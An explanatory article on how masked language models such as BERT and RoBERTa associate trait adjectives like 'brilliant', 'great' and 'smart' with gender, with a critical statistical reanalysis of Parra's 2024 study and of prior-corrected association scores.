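# Gendered trait adjectives in language models: why brilliant, great and smart carry different gender associations

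## What it means for a language model to give an adjective a gender

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words, having learned from a large body of text which words tend to occur together. Masked language models, one type, fill in a word missing from the middle of a sentence. Researchers use them to study trait adjectives, which describe or evaluate a person, such as brilliant, smart, kind or reliable.

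An adjective's gender lean is how much more strongly a model links it with one gender than with the other, on a stated measure. Two reasonable measures can give opposite results for the same word. The lean can also differ between models. In *UnMASKed*, Parra (2024) found that RoBERTa produced "brilliant" more often for women and "great" more often for men, although the two are similar compliments. In XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative, "brilliant" went more often with men, and "smart" was less gendered.

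### How a masked model fills a gap

BERT, which Google researchers released in October 2018, set the pattern for later models. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Their software cuts text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, so common words stay whole and rarer ones split into fragments. It then picks 15% of the pieces at random, replaces 80% of those with a marker for a missing word and 10% with a random piece, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to recover the original pieces from the words on both sides. After each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right piece somewhat more probable.

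For each gap the model computes a score *z* for every piece in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The probabilities a model assigns to the possible words for a blank add up to 1, so one word's probability can rise only if others fall. *Adversarial Examples Generation for Reducing Implicit Gender Bias in Pre-trained Models* (2021) reports that for "___ stands up next to someone", BERT assigns 43.5% to "He" and 19.5% to "She", which leaves 37% for the rest of the vocabulary.

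In this procedure, an adjective's gender lean is a comparison between probabilities rather than a male or female label, and the researcher has to choose which probabilities to compare.

### Hiding the pronoun or hiding the adjective

A researcher can hide the pronoun, as in "___ is brilliant", and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "he" and "she". Kurita, Vyas and colleagues did this with BERT in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), using sentences such as "___ is a programmer". A researcher can also hide the adjective, as in "She is a ___ worker", and compare the most probable adjectives for "she" and "he". Parra used both methods, but the findings about "brilliant", "great" and "smart" come from hiding the adjective.

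It's tempting to treat these as the same question asked backwards. They aren't, and an invented example shows why. Take 1,000 sentences about workers, 800 with "he" and 200 with "she". Suppose "brilliant" occurs in 12 of the first group and 6 of the second. Now hide the adjective. "Brilliant" fills the gap 1.5% of the time after "he" and 3% of the time after "she", so it leans female by two to one. Hide the pronoun instead, and 12 of the 18 "brilliant" sentences turn out to have "he", so the same word leans male by two to one. The rules of probability connect the two answers:

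$$\frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{brilliant})}{P(\text{she}\mid\text{brilliant})} = \frac{P(\text{brilliant}\mid\text{he})}{P(\text{brilliant}\mid\text{she})} \times \frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})}$$

In this example, that is ½ × 4 = 2. The factor of 4 has nothing to do with brilliance, and the usual correction divides it out. A ratio of four to one is plausible. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, report that "he" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text of the model they studied.

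When the adjective is hidden, the model divides probability among all the words that could fill the gap. If the researcher looks only at the top few predictions for each gender, "brilliant" can be missing from one list because other adjectives rank higher there, even if its own probability is nearly the same for both genders.

The two approaches can also disagree because the predictions of a masked model, unlike counts from real sentences, need not satisfy the equation above. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains this by counting. For sentences of length *L* and a vocabulary of size |*V*|, it takes |*V*|^*L* − 1 free numbers to fix the probability of every possible sentence. A masked model that predicts one gap at a time supplies *L*(|*V*|^*L* − |*V*|^(*L*−1)) of them. For two-word sentences in a two-word language, the model supplies four numbers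 where three would be enough, so the four can contradict each other. In a toy example from *CONTESTS* (2024), one route gives a two-word sentence a probability of 0.81 and the other gives it 0.01.

Young and colleagues measured this inconsistency in RoBERTa using 7,431 sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Each set involves eight conditional probabilities, and any seven of them determine the eighth. The calculated value and the model's own value differed by 0.836 on a natural-log scale in the smaller RoBERTa and 0.792 in the larger, or a factor of roughly 2.2. The test set used neighbouring words, and the researchers call their way of building it "somewhat unprincipled", so the figure may not carry over to pronouns and adjectives. Still, a factor of 2.2 is about the size of the lean in the invented example, so a modest lean on one measure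 could easily disappear on the other.

Hiding both words at once doesn't solve the problem. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that a masked model treats two hidden words as independent of each other, given the visible ones. It gives a probability for "she" in the first gap and a probability for "brilliant" in the second, but doesn't estimate whether either word makes the other more likely.

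### The male default

The factor P(he)/P(she) in the equation is one expression of the male default, a model's tendency to give "he" a higher probability than "she" whatever the sentence says. Jumelet and colleagues found it in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads from left to right. That model adds a fixed bonus to each word's score, whatever the input. The bonus was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", a gap that by itself multiplies the odds of "he" by about five. The effect on whole sentences depended on how explicit the evidence of gender was. The model gave "he" the higher probability in only 1.2% of cases after two unmistakably female nouns, such as "bride", but in 84.6% after two jobs that are merely stereotypical for women, such as nurse and housekeeper.

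A model may default to the male pronoun partly because men appear more often in its training text. Delobelle, Winters and Berendt (2020), in *RobBERT*, suspected this was true of their Dutch masked model. They used a control sentence like "___ goes to a [profession]", where the profession is somebody else's and so gives no information about the pronoun, yet the model ranked the male pronoun higher for every profession they tried. But frequency probably doesn't fully explain such defaults, because the LSTM also defaulted to singular verbs, even though the plural verbs used in the test were over five times as common as the singular ones in its training text.

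A model's general tilt toward "he" can be mistaken for a gender association specific to one trait adjective. Kurita and colleagues found that BERT tied 80.0% of a list of positive traits more strongly to "he" than to "she", and 78.9% of a list of negative traits. Because the two figures are so close, the first is not good evidence that BERT favors men. Both come from a score that already adjusts for how likely each pronoun was to begin with, so the adjustment did not produce an even split.

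The default pronoun varies with the model and the kind of sentence. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested 28 generative language models on sentences without strongly gendered words. They counted a model as neutral on a sentence if neither the "he" version nor the "she" version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. Depending on the model and the test set, only about 9% to 41% of sentences met that standard. In sentences about occupations, the larger models all favoured "he" by more than 40 percentage points. In short sentences on mixed topics, OPT 6.7B and Mixtral favoured "he" by about 50 points, while MPT 30B favoured "she" by 58 and OLMo-7B by 48. So a researcher has to measure the default for each model and each kind of sentence rather than assume that it is "he".

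Further training can weaken a model's preference for masculine forms. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and a translation model, TowerBase, used the masculine form about 85% of the time when the source text gave no clue to gender. A version of TowerBase trained further to follow instructions did so much less often.

### The models, and why they are still in use

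Most of the work on trait adjectives concerns five masked models and their variants:

- BERT (October 2018) is the original. Its base version has 110 million parameters and its large version 340 million.
- RoBERTa (July 2019) has the same basic design with more thorough training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, had concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained".
- ALBERT (September 2019) is a slimmed-down BERT that uses the same parameters in every layer. The base version has about 12 million.
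- DistilBERT (October 2019) is a smaller network that learned partly by imitating BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, report that it is 40% smaller and keeps 97% of BERT's language understanding.
- XLM-RoBERTa (November 2019, with a conference version in 2020) applies the approach to web text in 100 languages, as *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) describes.

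These models are old and small by current standards. RoBERTa's large version has 355 million parameters, while Llama-2 70B, a generative model from 2023 that newer ones have since surpassed, has about 200 times as many.

Masked language models remain appealing partly because they are convenient. Anyone can download them, they run on modest hardware, and they give a probability for any word in any position using the whole sentence. A generative model uses only what comes before a word, so the same test is harder to set up. Masked models also have practical uses in which trait adjectives matter. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) point to psychologists who estimate personality from social media posts, and to organisations that infer applicants' attributes from job applications, interviews and résumés. The studies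 they cite date from 2023 or earlier, so it isn't clear how much of this work has since moved to larger generative models.

### Association, stereotype and harm

A gender lean is a statistical association, and calling it a stereotype or a harm takes further argument. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020) makes this distinction for occupations by comparing BERT's associations with US workforce figures for 60 jobs: 20 in which women hold at least 88% of the posts, 20 in which they hold under 4%, and 20 with a roughly even split. If BERT links a job with men, the association reflects the labour market when nearly all the people who do the job are men, but looks like a stereotype when the split is even.

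*Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of models for clinical notes, applies the same caution to medicine. Many illnesses are more common in one sex, so a statistically significant difference in scores doesn't by itself show unintended bias. Shrestha and colleagues note that computer scientists tend to call an inequality in ratings a bias, whereas psychologists record a difference without necessarily seeing it as bias.

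This check is much harder to run on adjectives, because no statistical agency counts how many men and women are brilliant. Researchers can instead compare a model with how writers use the word or how people rate themselves or each other, but either may contain the prejudice in question. A match between a model and human usage would show where the gender association could have come from, but not that it is fair.

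A gendered association does not necessarily cause harm. Bartl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm, following earlier work by Blodgett and colleagues. Representational harm is damage to how a group appears, for instance when a model's associations make women who do a job invisible. Allocational harm is the loss of something concrete, such as a place on a shortlist. Even an accurate association can cause allocational harm. For example, a résumé-ranking system that starts from the true share of women in engineering may put a qualified woman at a disadvantage before it processes her résumé. But the gender lean of "brilliant" in RoBERTa can't deprive anyone of a job until someone builds the model into such a system, and gap-filling tests alone can't show how much of the lean would carry over to the final ranking.

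Nearly all of these tests also compare just two genders. Parra compared "he", "him" and "his" with "she", "her" and "hers", after a preliminary look at other pronouns gave no consistent results. Belem and colleagues tried generating sentences with singular "they" but dropped it because the output was ungrammatical. Leaving out other pronouns can change whether a model appears biased. Shrestha and colleagues found ALBERT unbiased between men and women, but it showed the strongest bias of any model in the study against coined pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". Singular "they" is more familiar than these, but *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) found that English models still gave it a lower probability than "he" after a gender-neutral singular noun.

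## The experiment that compared brilliant, great and smart in six models

The comparison of RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa on "brilliant", "great" and "smart" takes up three sentences of a ten-page paper. Iñigo Parra, of the University of Alabama, presented the paper at a student research workshop in March 2024. Earlier tests of gender bias had relied on large collections of sentences, and Parra wanted to know whether a small, carefully written set would be enough. Parra's test sentences are all in English, and most are about work because bias is especially harmful in hiring.

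The study covers six masked language models. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa were trained on English text, and each has a multilingual counterpart: BERT-multilingual, DistilBERT-multilingual and XLM-RoBERTa. One experiment hid the pronoun, and the other hid an adjective, adverb or verb.

### The adjective test

Parra wrote ten adjective prompts with "he" and ten with "she", such as "She is a ___ teacher", and took each model's five most probable words for every blank. That gives at most 50 adjectives per gender from each model, and probably fewer, since Parra threw out any word that wasn't an adjective.

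Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives an example of such a list on its documentation page *RoBERTa base model*. The top five words for "Hello I'm a ___ model" are "male" (33.1%), "female" (4.7%), "professional" (4.2%), "fashion" (3.7%) and "Russian" (3.3%). "Fashion" is a noun, so only four of the five would count under a strict reading of the rule.

Parra next looked for shared predictions, which Parra calls parallel pairs. For example, "beautiful" counts as a shared prediction if it is among a model's top five predictions for both "He is a ___ worker" and "She is a ___ worker". Parra then compared how strongly the model predicted the word for each gender.

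The paper gives the number of shared predictions for each model and the percentage that were adjectives. The counts below are calculated from these figures. BERT, for instance, had 77 shared predictions, of which 51.9%, or 40, were adjectives.

| Model | Shared adjectives | Leans reported |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40 | "successful" slightly male |
| BERT-multilingual | 29 | "successful" even; "brilliant" much as in BERT; "beautiful" less balanced than in BERT |
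| DistilBERT | 31 | "brilliant", "skilled" and "talented" about even; "gifted", "prolific" and "successful" male |
| DistilBERT-multilingual | 9 | "mechanical" male; "versatile" less even than in DistilBERT |
| RoBERTa | 33 | "brilliant" strongly female; "great" strongly male |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 17 | "brilliant" male; "smart" less gendered |

Of the three words, only "brilliant" has results from several models. It leaned female in RoBERTa, male in XLM-RoBERTa and was about even in DistilBERT. Parra reports that it behaved similarly in BERT and multilingual BERT but doesn't give a direction. "Great" is mentioned only for RoBERTa, and "smart" only for XLM-RoBERTa. Parra describes "smart" as less gendered, but it isn't clear whether the comparison is with "smart" in RoBERTa or "brilliant" in XLM-RoBERTa.

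The results for "successful" were more consistent. It leaned male in BERT and DistilBERT, and the adverb "successfully" leaned male in BERT and RoBERTa. DistilBERT was trained partly to match BERT's outputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but RoBERTa's result for the adverb adds some independent support.

Parra also found gender associations in other adverbs and in verbs. BERT gave "led" twice the probability in male contexts and "edited" almost twice. In RoBERTa, "leads" and "aggressively" were more associated with men, and "attends" and "remembers" with women. XLM-RoBERTa produced no usable adverbs.

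### How much evidence there is for each word

Most of the top five adjectives that BERT and RoBERTa offered were the same whether the sentence began with "he" or "she". BERT offered the same adjective for both genders in 40 of a possible 50 cases, or four of five on an average prompt, and RoBERTa did so in 33 of 50. RoBERTa offered "brilliant" for both genders, so the word's gender lean in that model is a difference in degree.

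The method compares only adjectives that make the top five for both "she" and "he", so it can't detect stronger gender associations. An adjective that makes the top five only for "she" seems more gendered than one that makes both lists, but the comparison excludes it, even if it ranks fourth for "she" and sixth for "he". Parra did notice that some words ranked several places lower for one gender than for the other.

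The margins between a model's predicted words can be narrow. In Hugging Face's *XLM-RoBERTa (base-sized model)*, the third most likely word for the blank in "Hello I'm a ___ model" is "model", with a probability of 3.3%, and the fourth and fifth words have probabilities of 3.0% and 2.6%.

The result for each word also rests on very few sentences. With ten prompts per gender, no adjective can be a shared prediction more than ten times, and most must have been shared less often. Suppose "brilliant" was shared on five prompts and leaned female on all five. If each prompt were equally likely to lean either way, all five would still lean the same way one time in 16, which misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With all ten prompts, at least nine would have to agree to meet that threshold. The models give the same answer to a given prompt every time, so the uncertainty is about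 whether another ten sentences about work would have given the same result.

Parra doesn't report how many prompts were used for each adjective, the probabilities, or any significance tests. The published results therefore don't show whether RoBERTa's gender lean on "brilliant" is large and consistent or comes from one or two sentences.

Nor does the paper define the "prediction rate" on which the RoBERTa finding depends. There are at least two candidates:

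- **A count.** The rate could be the number of prompts on which the word made the top five.
- **A probability.** It could be the probability the model gave the word, perhaps averaged over prompts.

The count and the average probability can disagree. If "brilliant" made the top five on six "she" prompts and four "he" prompts, but had an average probability of 5% on the "she" prompts and 8% on the "he" prompts, it would lean female by count and male by probability.

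Probability seems the more likely reading, because a shared prediction includes the word once for "he" and once for "she", so the counts would always be equal. The statement that "led" had double the probability in male contexts also supports this reading. But Parra also refers to the "prediction frequency" of "successful", which sounds more like a count. Even with an average of probabilities, a single prompt on which the word scored very highly could account for most of the value.

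The wording of the prompts also limits the results. In the published examples the blank comes after "a", so adjectives that need "an", such as "intelligent" and "excellent", had little chance of appearing, even though they are some of the closest alternatives to "brilliant" and "smart". The examples also attach the adjective to a job, and "a brilliant artist" may not have the same gender lean as "a brilliant engineer". An analysis of ten mixed occupations can't separate the effect of the adjective from that of the job.

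### The pronoun test

The other experiment was larger and used formal statistics. It hid the pronoun in sentences such as "___ is an engineer", grouped into seven fields of work. For each sentence Parra added up the probabilities of three male pronouns and of three female ones, a measure called gender-associated token confidence (GTC):

$$\text{GTC}_M = P(\text{he}) + P(\text{him}) + P(\text{his})$$

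$$\text{GTC}_F = P(\text{she}) + P(\text{her}) + P(\text{hers})$$

Since "him is an engineer" isn't grammatical, in practice this should mostly be a comparison of "he" with "she".

Parra summarised each field with Vargha and Delaney's A, an effect size, which measures how big a difference is rather than whether chance could explain it. A is the probability that a male total picked at random from the field is higher than a female total picked at random. A value of 1 means that every male total was higher than every female total, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 means no difference. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, a guide by Fiel Peres, gives the conventional cut-offs as 0.56 for a small effect, 0.64 for a medium one and 0.71 for a large one. When female totals tend to be higher, the matching cut-offs are 0.44, 0.36 and 0.29.

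| Field | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT-multilingual | DistilBERT-multilingual | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Art and design | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Health and wellbeing | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Finance | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Service management | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
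| Fashion | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Sports | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

All three English models favoured "he" in every field except fashion, even in service management and art and design, which Parra had classed in advance as stereotypically female. A general male default would produce much the same pattern, and GTC doesn't correct for it. The differences between fields are more informative, because a preference for "he" that is the same in every sentence can't explain BERT's drop from 1.00 in STEM to 0.16 in fashion.

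Two details don't add up. The first is the number of sentences. Parra describes 100 prompts per field, or 700 in all, but the test statistics fit 60. The significance test was the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows:

1. For each sentence, subtract the female total from the male total.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring plus and minus signs, so that the smallest gets rank 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the sentences where the male total was higher. The sum is V.

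If the male total is higher in all *n* sentences, V reaches its maximum of *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 5,050 for 100 sentences and 1,830 for 60. The published V for BERT in STEM, where A is 1.00, is exactly 1,830. Four other results have the same V, and none is higher. The p-values are also consistent with 60 sentences. For example, XLM-RoBERTa's V of 818 in service management has a p-value of 0.47, which is correct for 60 sentences. With 100, a V that low would be very strong evidence of a lean toward "she". So the analysis almost certainly covered 420 sentences rather than 700. That is still plenty to detect the large effects in the table, but it leaves 280 prompts unexplained.

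The second slip is that Parra describes DistilBERT-multilingual's value of 0.37 in health and wellbeing as a small effect favouring men, when values below 0.5 on this scale favour women. The V of 543 also indicates an effect favouring women, since it is well below the midpoint of 915.

A more serious question is whether the study accounted for capital letters. The pronouns in the definition of GTC are all in lower case, but in the published examples the blank opens the sentence, where English requires "He" or "She". RoBERTa treats "He" and "he" as different words, and according to Hugging Face, DistilBERT-multilingual is case-sensitive too. If the software looked up only the lower-case forms, it missed these models' most likely answers and compared two less likely ones. DistilBERT-multilingual also has the most unusual column in the table. Parra doesn't explain how the study handled capitals,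 or whether it used the version of BERT that ignores them.

### Whether multilingual models are less biased

Parra concludes that multilingual models tend to be less biased, probably because they learn from more diverse text. The main figure supporting this comes from the pronoun test, which compared three pairs of models across seven fields. The multilingual model's A was closer to the neutral value of 0.5 in 14 of the 21 comparisons, or "almost 67%".

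The advantage is clear for DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which account for ten of the 14 cases, but less so for BERT. In the BERT pair, the multilingual version did better in four fields and worse in three, and six of the seven differences were no larger than 0.07. The exception was fashion, where A went from 0.16 in BERT to 0.63 in BERT-multilingual. This is nearer to neutral only because the multilingual model favoured "he" in fashion, as it did in all seven fields, so a stronger male default can look like a reduction in bias.

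The 67% also depends on the choice of effect size. A is meant for two independent groups, but each male total here belongs with the female total for the same sentence. For paired data like this, Fiel Peres describes a matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation:

$$r_c = \frac{R_+ - R_-}{n(n+1)/2}$$

*R*₊ is V, and *R*₋ is the sum of the remaining ranks. The result runs from −1, if "she" is favored in every sentence, to 1, if "he" is. Converting the published V values, with *n* = 60, lowers the multilingual models' score from 14 of 21 cases to 12 (57%). BERT-multilingual is then more lopsided than BERT in five fields, less lopsided in one and equally lopsided in the other.

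Some individual results change more. In finance, DistilBERT-multilingual has an A of 0.43, which Parra classes as a negligible effect, but the paired measure gives −0.45, a large effect toward "she" by the guide's cut-offs. The model's values are still less extreme than DistilBERT's in most fields.

Such instability is common in the field. Yu, Kim and Choi (2024), in *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, tested masked models in five languages and found that results often flipped when they applied a different scoring method to the same data. They recommend large datasets and several measures, roughly the opposite of the small-dataset approach Parra set out to try.

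The adjective results give little evidence that the multilingual models are more balanced. "Successful" was more even in BERT-multilingual than in BERT, but "beautiful" was less even and "brilliant" was about the same. Parra reports that DistilBERT and its multilingual version generally behaved alike. Parra also describes XLM-RoBERTa as more balanced than RoBERTa, but the example given is that "brilliant" leaned male instead of female.

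If anything, the number of shared adjectives suggests the opposite, that the multilingual models are more biased. A model that treats "he" and "she" alike should offer many of the same words for both. The three English models had 104 shared adjectives in total and the multilingual models had 55, and the English model had more in every pair. This is weak evidence, because the multilingual models may have produced more words that weren't adjectives. XLM-RoBERTa's failure to produce adverbs makes that plausible. Without the number of discarded words, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from gender.

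Even a reliable difference between the paired models wouldn't show that multilingual training caused it. XLM-RoBERTa, for example, also differs from RoBERTa in the source and amount of its training text. A fairer test would change only the number of languages. Levy, John and colleagues (2023) came closer to this in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*. They trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia articles in English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Hebrew, with the same number of articles for each language. They trained some models on one language and others on all five, including one whose total training text was no larger than a single-language model's. They then trained each model further for sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and compared its scores for sentences about different groups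 of people. Using several languages in the first stage had no consistent effect on bias, but using several in the second stage was likely to increase it.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) got a less favourable result in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*. They compared sentiment scores for pairs of sentences such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and the same sentence with "her". Systems built on a multilingual model and trained for the task in English were usually more biased than systems built for one language, and most of the increase came from the multilingual model rather than the English training. In Japanese, the single-language system had almost no gender bias, but the multilingual one had a marked bias against men. However, the increase was much larger for race than for gender, and the ready-made models differed in more than their languages.

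Both studies measured sentiment scores, which are quite different from the choice of adjective in "She is a ___ teacher". More diverse training text could still reduce bias in trait adjectives, but the studies are evidence against the idea that it reduces bias in general.

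## How an adjective's gender lean is scored against its sentence

A model that gives "he" a higher probability than "she" in "___ is brilliant" may do so for reasons unrelated to the word "brilliant". Parra's pronoun test had this weakness. To measure a trait adjective's gender lean, researchers need a baseline that shows how much the adjective changes the model's predictions.

### What the raw ratio records

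The simplest score is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". A ratio above 1 can be weak evidence of a male lean, as Delobelle and colleagues' results from their Dutch model show. They translated a list of English professions that crowdworkers had rated as more male or more female, and put each profession into three templates. In two of these, the pronoun and the profession refer to the same person. The third is their control sentence, "___ goes to a [profession]".

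The measure for each sentence was the gap between the two pronouns' ranks among the model's predictions. In the control sentence, this gap did not correlate with a profession's rated gender, as one would hope. When the pronoun and the profession referred to the same person, the gap correlated with the ratings. The male pronoun still ranked higher for every profession except "actrice" (actress), even for others with a feminine ending.

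The gap's direction therefore carried almost no information about a profession, though its size did. For "brilliant", a three-to-one ratio in favour of "he" could be a strong male lean in a model that otherwise splits evenly, or a female lean in a model that otherwise favours "he" by five to one.

### Correcting for the prior probability

Kurita and colleagues get their baseline by running the same test with the trait hidden. For "he" and "brilliant", the procedure is:

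1. Write a short sentence containing both words, such as "he is brilliant".
2. Hide the pronoun and record the probability of "he" in "___ is brilliant". This is *p*(target).
3. Hide the trait as well and record the probability of "he" in the first gap of "___ is ___". This is the prior probability, *p*(prior).
4. Divide the target probability by the prior and take the natural logarithm. The result is the association score for "he".
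5. Do the same for "she" and subtract.

$$\text{lean} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{target}}(\text{he})}{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{target}}(\text{she})}{p_{\text{prior}}(\text{she})}$$

A positive result is a male lean and a negative one a female lean. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | "he" | "she" | "he" divided by "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brilliant" visible | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
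| Trait hidden | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Visible divided by hidden | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Natural logarithm | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.51 |

The raw ratio is three to one in favour of "he", but the corrected score is ln 0.6 = −0.51, a female lean. "Brilliant" makes both pronouns more probable and words such as "it" and "this" less probable, but it doubles the probability of "she" and raises that of "he" by only a fifth. The measure of lean is therefore the difference between the two pronouns' association scores, since the score for "he" can be positive even when the adjective leans female.

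The raw ratio is still valid for anyone worried about which pronouns the model chooses, because software that used this model to fill in missing pronouns would still choose "he" for a brilliant person. The corrected score measures only what the word "brilliant" adds.

Kurita and colleagues checked their score on sets of words from psychological research on implicit associations. An older method, which compares the lists of numbers that represent words inside BERT, found no significant associations. Their score linked men more than women with careers relative to family (an effect size of 1.13), maths relative to the arts (0.85) and science relative to the arts (0.96). These results are for groups of words, so they don't show that the score is reliable for each word.

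They also compared the score with how a BERT-based system worked out whom a pronoun referred to. On average, the system gave a 13.9% probability that a female pronoun referred to neither of the two people named, against 11.5% for a male pronoun, although the training examples were almost evenly balanced. This was more common in passages on topics that the score had linked with men. The correlation was statistically significant but only 0.21, so a passage's score would be a poor predictor of how the system handled it.

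### The same lean from either direction

By Bayes' rule, the corrected ratio should also show how much more often "brilliant" follows "he" than "she". Rearranging the equation that connects the two directions gives:

$$\frac{P(\text{brilliant}\mid\text{he})}{P(\text{brilliant}\mid\text{she})} = \frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{brilliant})\,/\,P(\text{she}\mid\text{brilliant})}{P(\text{he})\,/\,P(\text{she})} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6$$

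If "brilliant" fills the trait gap 1% of the time overall, it should fill it 1.2% of the time after "he" and 2% after "she", again a ratio of 0.6.

The association score is closely related to pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists use to measure how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{he},\text{brilliant}) = \ln\frac{P(\text{he},\text{brilliant})}{P(\text{he})\,P(\text{brilliant})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{brilliant})}{P(\text{he})}$$

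The association score has the same form as the last expression but uses the model's probabilities. Kurita and colleagues don't mention PMI, but the connection is useful because anyone can calculate PMI from word counts and so, in principle, compare a model with its training text on the same scale.

The same shift in probability has a larger effect on the PMI score of a less probable word. In the invented example, moving 0.05 of probability from "he" to "she" would lower the score for "he" by 0.11 and raise the score for "she" by 0.41. Because no probability can exceed 1, the maximum score is also lower for "he" (ln 2 = 0.69) than for "she" (ln 10 = 2.30).

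A real masked model can violate these equations because its probabilities come from three different arrangements of gaps (pronoun hidden, trait hidden, both hidden). *CONTESTS* contrasts this with a hypothetical masked model that takes its predictions directly from counts of word sequences. That model's probabilities would all come from one table, so they would have to be consistent.

The discrepancy that Young and colleagues found in RoBERTa, a factor of about 2.2, could turn a ratio of 0.6 into 1.3, changing a female lean into a male one. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy of 0.753 on a log scale, or a factor of about 2.1, for ModernBERT-base, a newer masked model with 150 million parameters. The same test gives zero for GPT-2, a generative model, because a model that predicts each word from the ones before it assigns a single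 probability to each sentence. The discrepancy was also larger where the two words had more influence on each other, which is a problem for studying strong associations.

When the pronoun and the adjective are both masked, the model treats them as independent. This is less of a problem for the prior probability than it might seem, because the score uses only the pronoun's probability. According to *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, training teaches the model to estimate this kind of probability, averaged over every word that could fill the adjective's place.

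The same paper tests a repair for this inconsistency, an algorithm that searches for a single set of probabilities for all possible word pairs that comes as close as possible to the model's separate predictions. A gender lean calculated from that set would be the same in both directions. The repair also improved the predictions, cutting BERT's perplexity (a measure of uncertainty, where lower is better) from 74.7 to 21.6 for neighbouring words in one set of sentences. But it takes more than 28,000 runs of the model per sentence, and the experiments covered general word pairs rather than pronouns and traits. A precaution that takes less computation is to measure the lean in both directions and distrust any adjective whose lean changes sign.

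### Why zero isn't always neutral

Even after this correction, about 80% of both the positive and the negative traits that Kurita and colleagues tested leaned male. The share was higher for the job titles of highly paid public employees (88.5%) and for technology skills (84.0%). It is unclear why so many terms lean male if the prior removes the male default.

In a consistent model, it can't be true of everything. The prior is an average over all the words *w* that could fill the trait gap, weighted by how probable each one is:

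$$P(\text{he}) = \sum_w P(\text{he}\mid w)\,P(w)$$

Dividing both sides by P(he) shows that the "visible divided by hidden" ratio for "he" must average exactly 1 across those words, and the same is true for "she". So if some words raise "he" more than "she", others must do the reverse.

Two explanations remain for the 80%. One is that a list of traits isn't typical of what follows "he is" or "she is". The gap could also hold "dead", "married", "here" or the start of a longer phrase, and some of these may lean female strongly enough to balance the traits. The other is the inconsistency between arrangements of gaps. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two, but under either explanation a score of zero means "no different from the average filler", which is a strange baseline for complimentary adjectives.

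It makes more sense to compare the score for "brilliant" with the scores for other traits in the same template than with zero. If most traits in a model score around +0.4, a trait that scores +0.1 leans male by the formula, but less so than most of the others.

### What the score finds for occupations

Jobs test the method better than traits do, because workforce statistics give an independent standard. Bartl and colleagues made 5,400 English sentences by combining their 60 occupations with five templates, such as "[person] works as a [job]" and "[person] wants to become a [job]", and 18 words or phrases for people, such as "he" and "my mother". They followed Kurita and colleagues' steps, hiding each word of a multi-word job title separately. The table gives BERT's average association scores and, in the last column, the difference between them. A positive difference means a male lean.

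| Who does the job | Female words | Male words | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| An even mix | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | −1.18 |

The score puts the three groups in the right order. Relative to the baseline, the model favours male words by a factor of about 2.7 for male jobs and female words by a factor of about 3.3 for female jobs. This is good evidence that the method detects real patterns in a model, at least when it averages over 20 jobs and many sentences.

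The evenly mixed jobs lean male by a factor of about 1.5, which Bartl and colleagues attribute to a cultural assumption that a worker is a man unless the job is typically female. That is plausible, but unlike the ordering of the groups, the male lean depends on where neutral lies, and the zero point has the same problem here as it does for traits.

Scores for female words vary more (−0.83 to 0.50) than scores for male words (−0.68 to 0.16). Bartl and colleagues suggest that female words are the marked case in language and male words are the default. Part of the difference may just be arithmetic, since the same shift in probability will move the scores for female words further if those words have lower priors.

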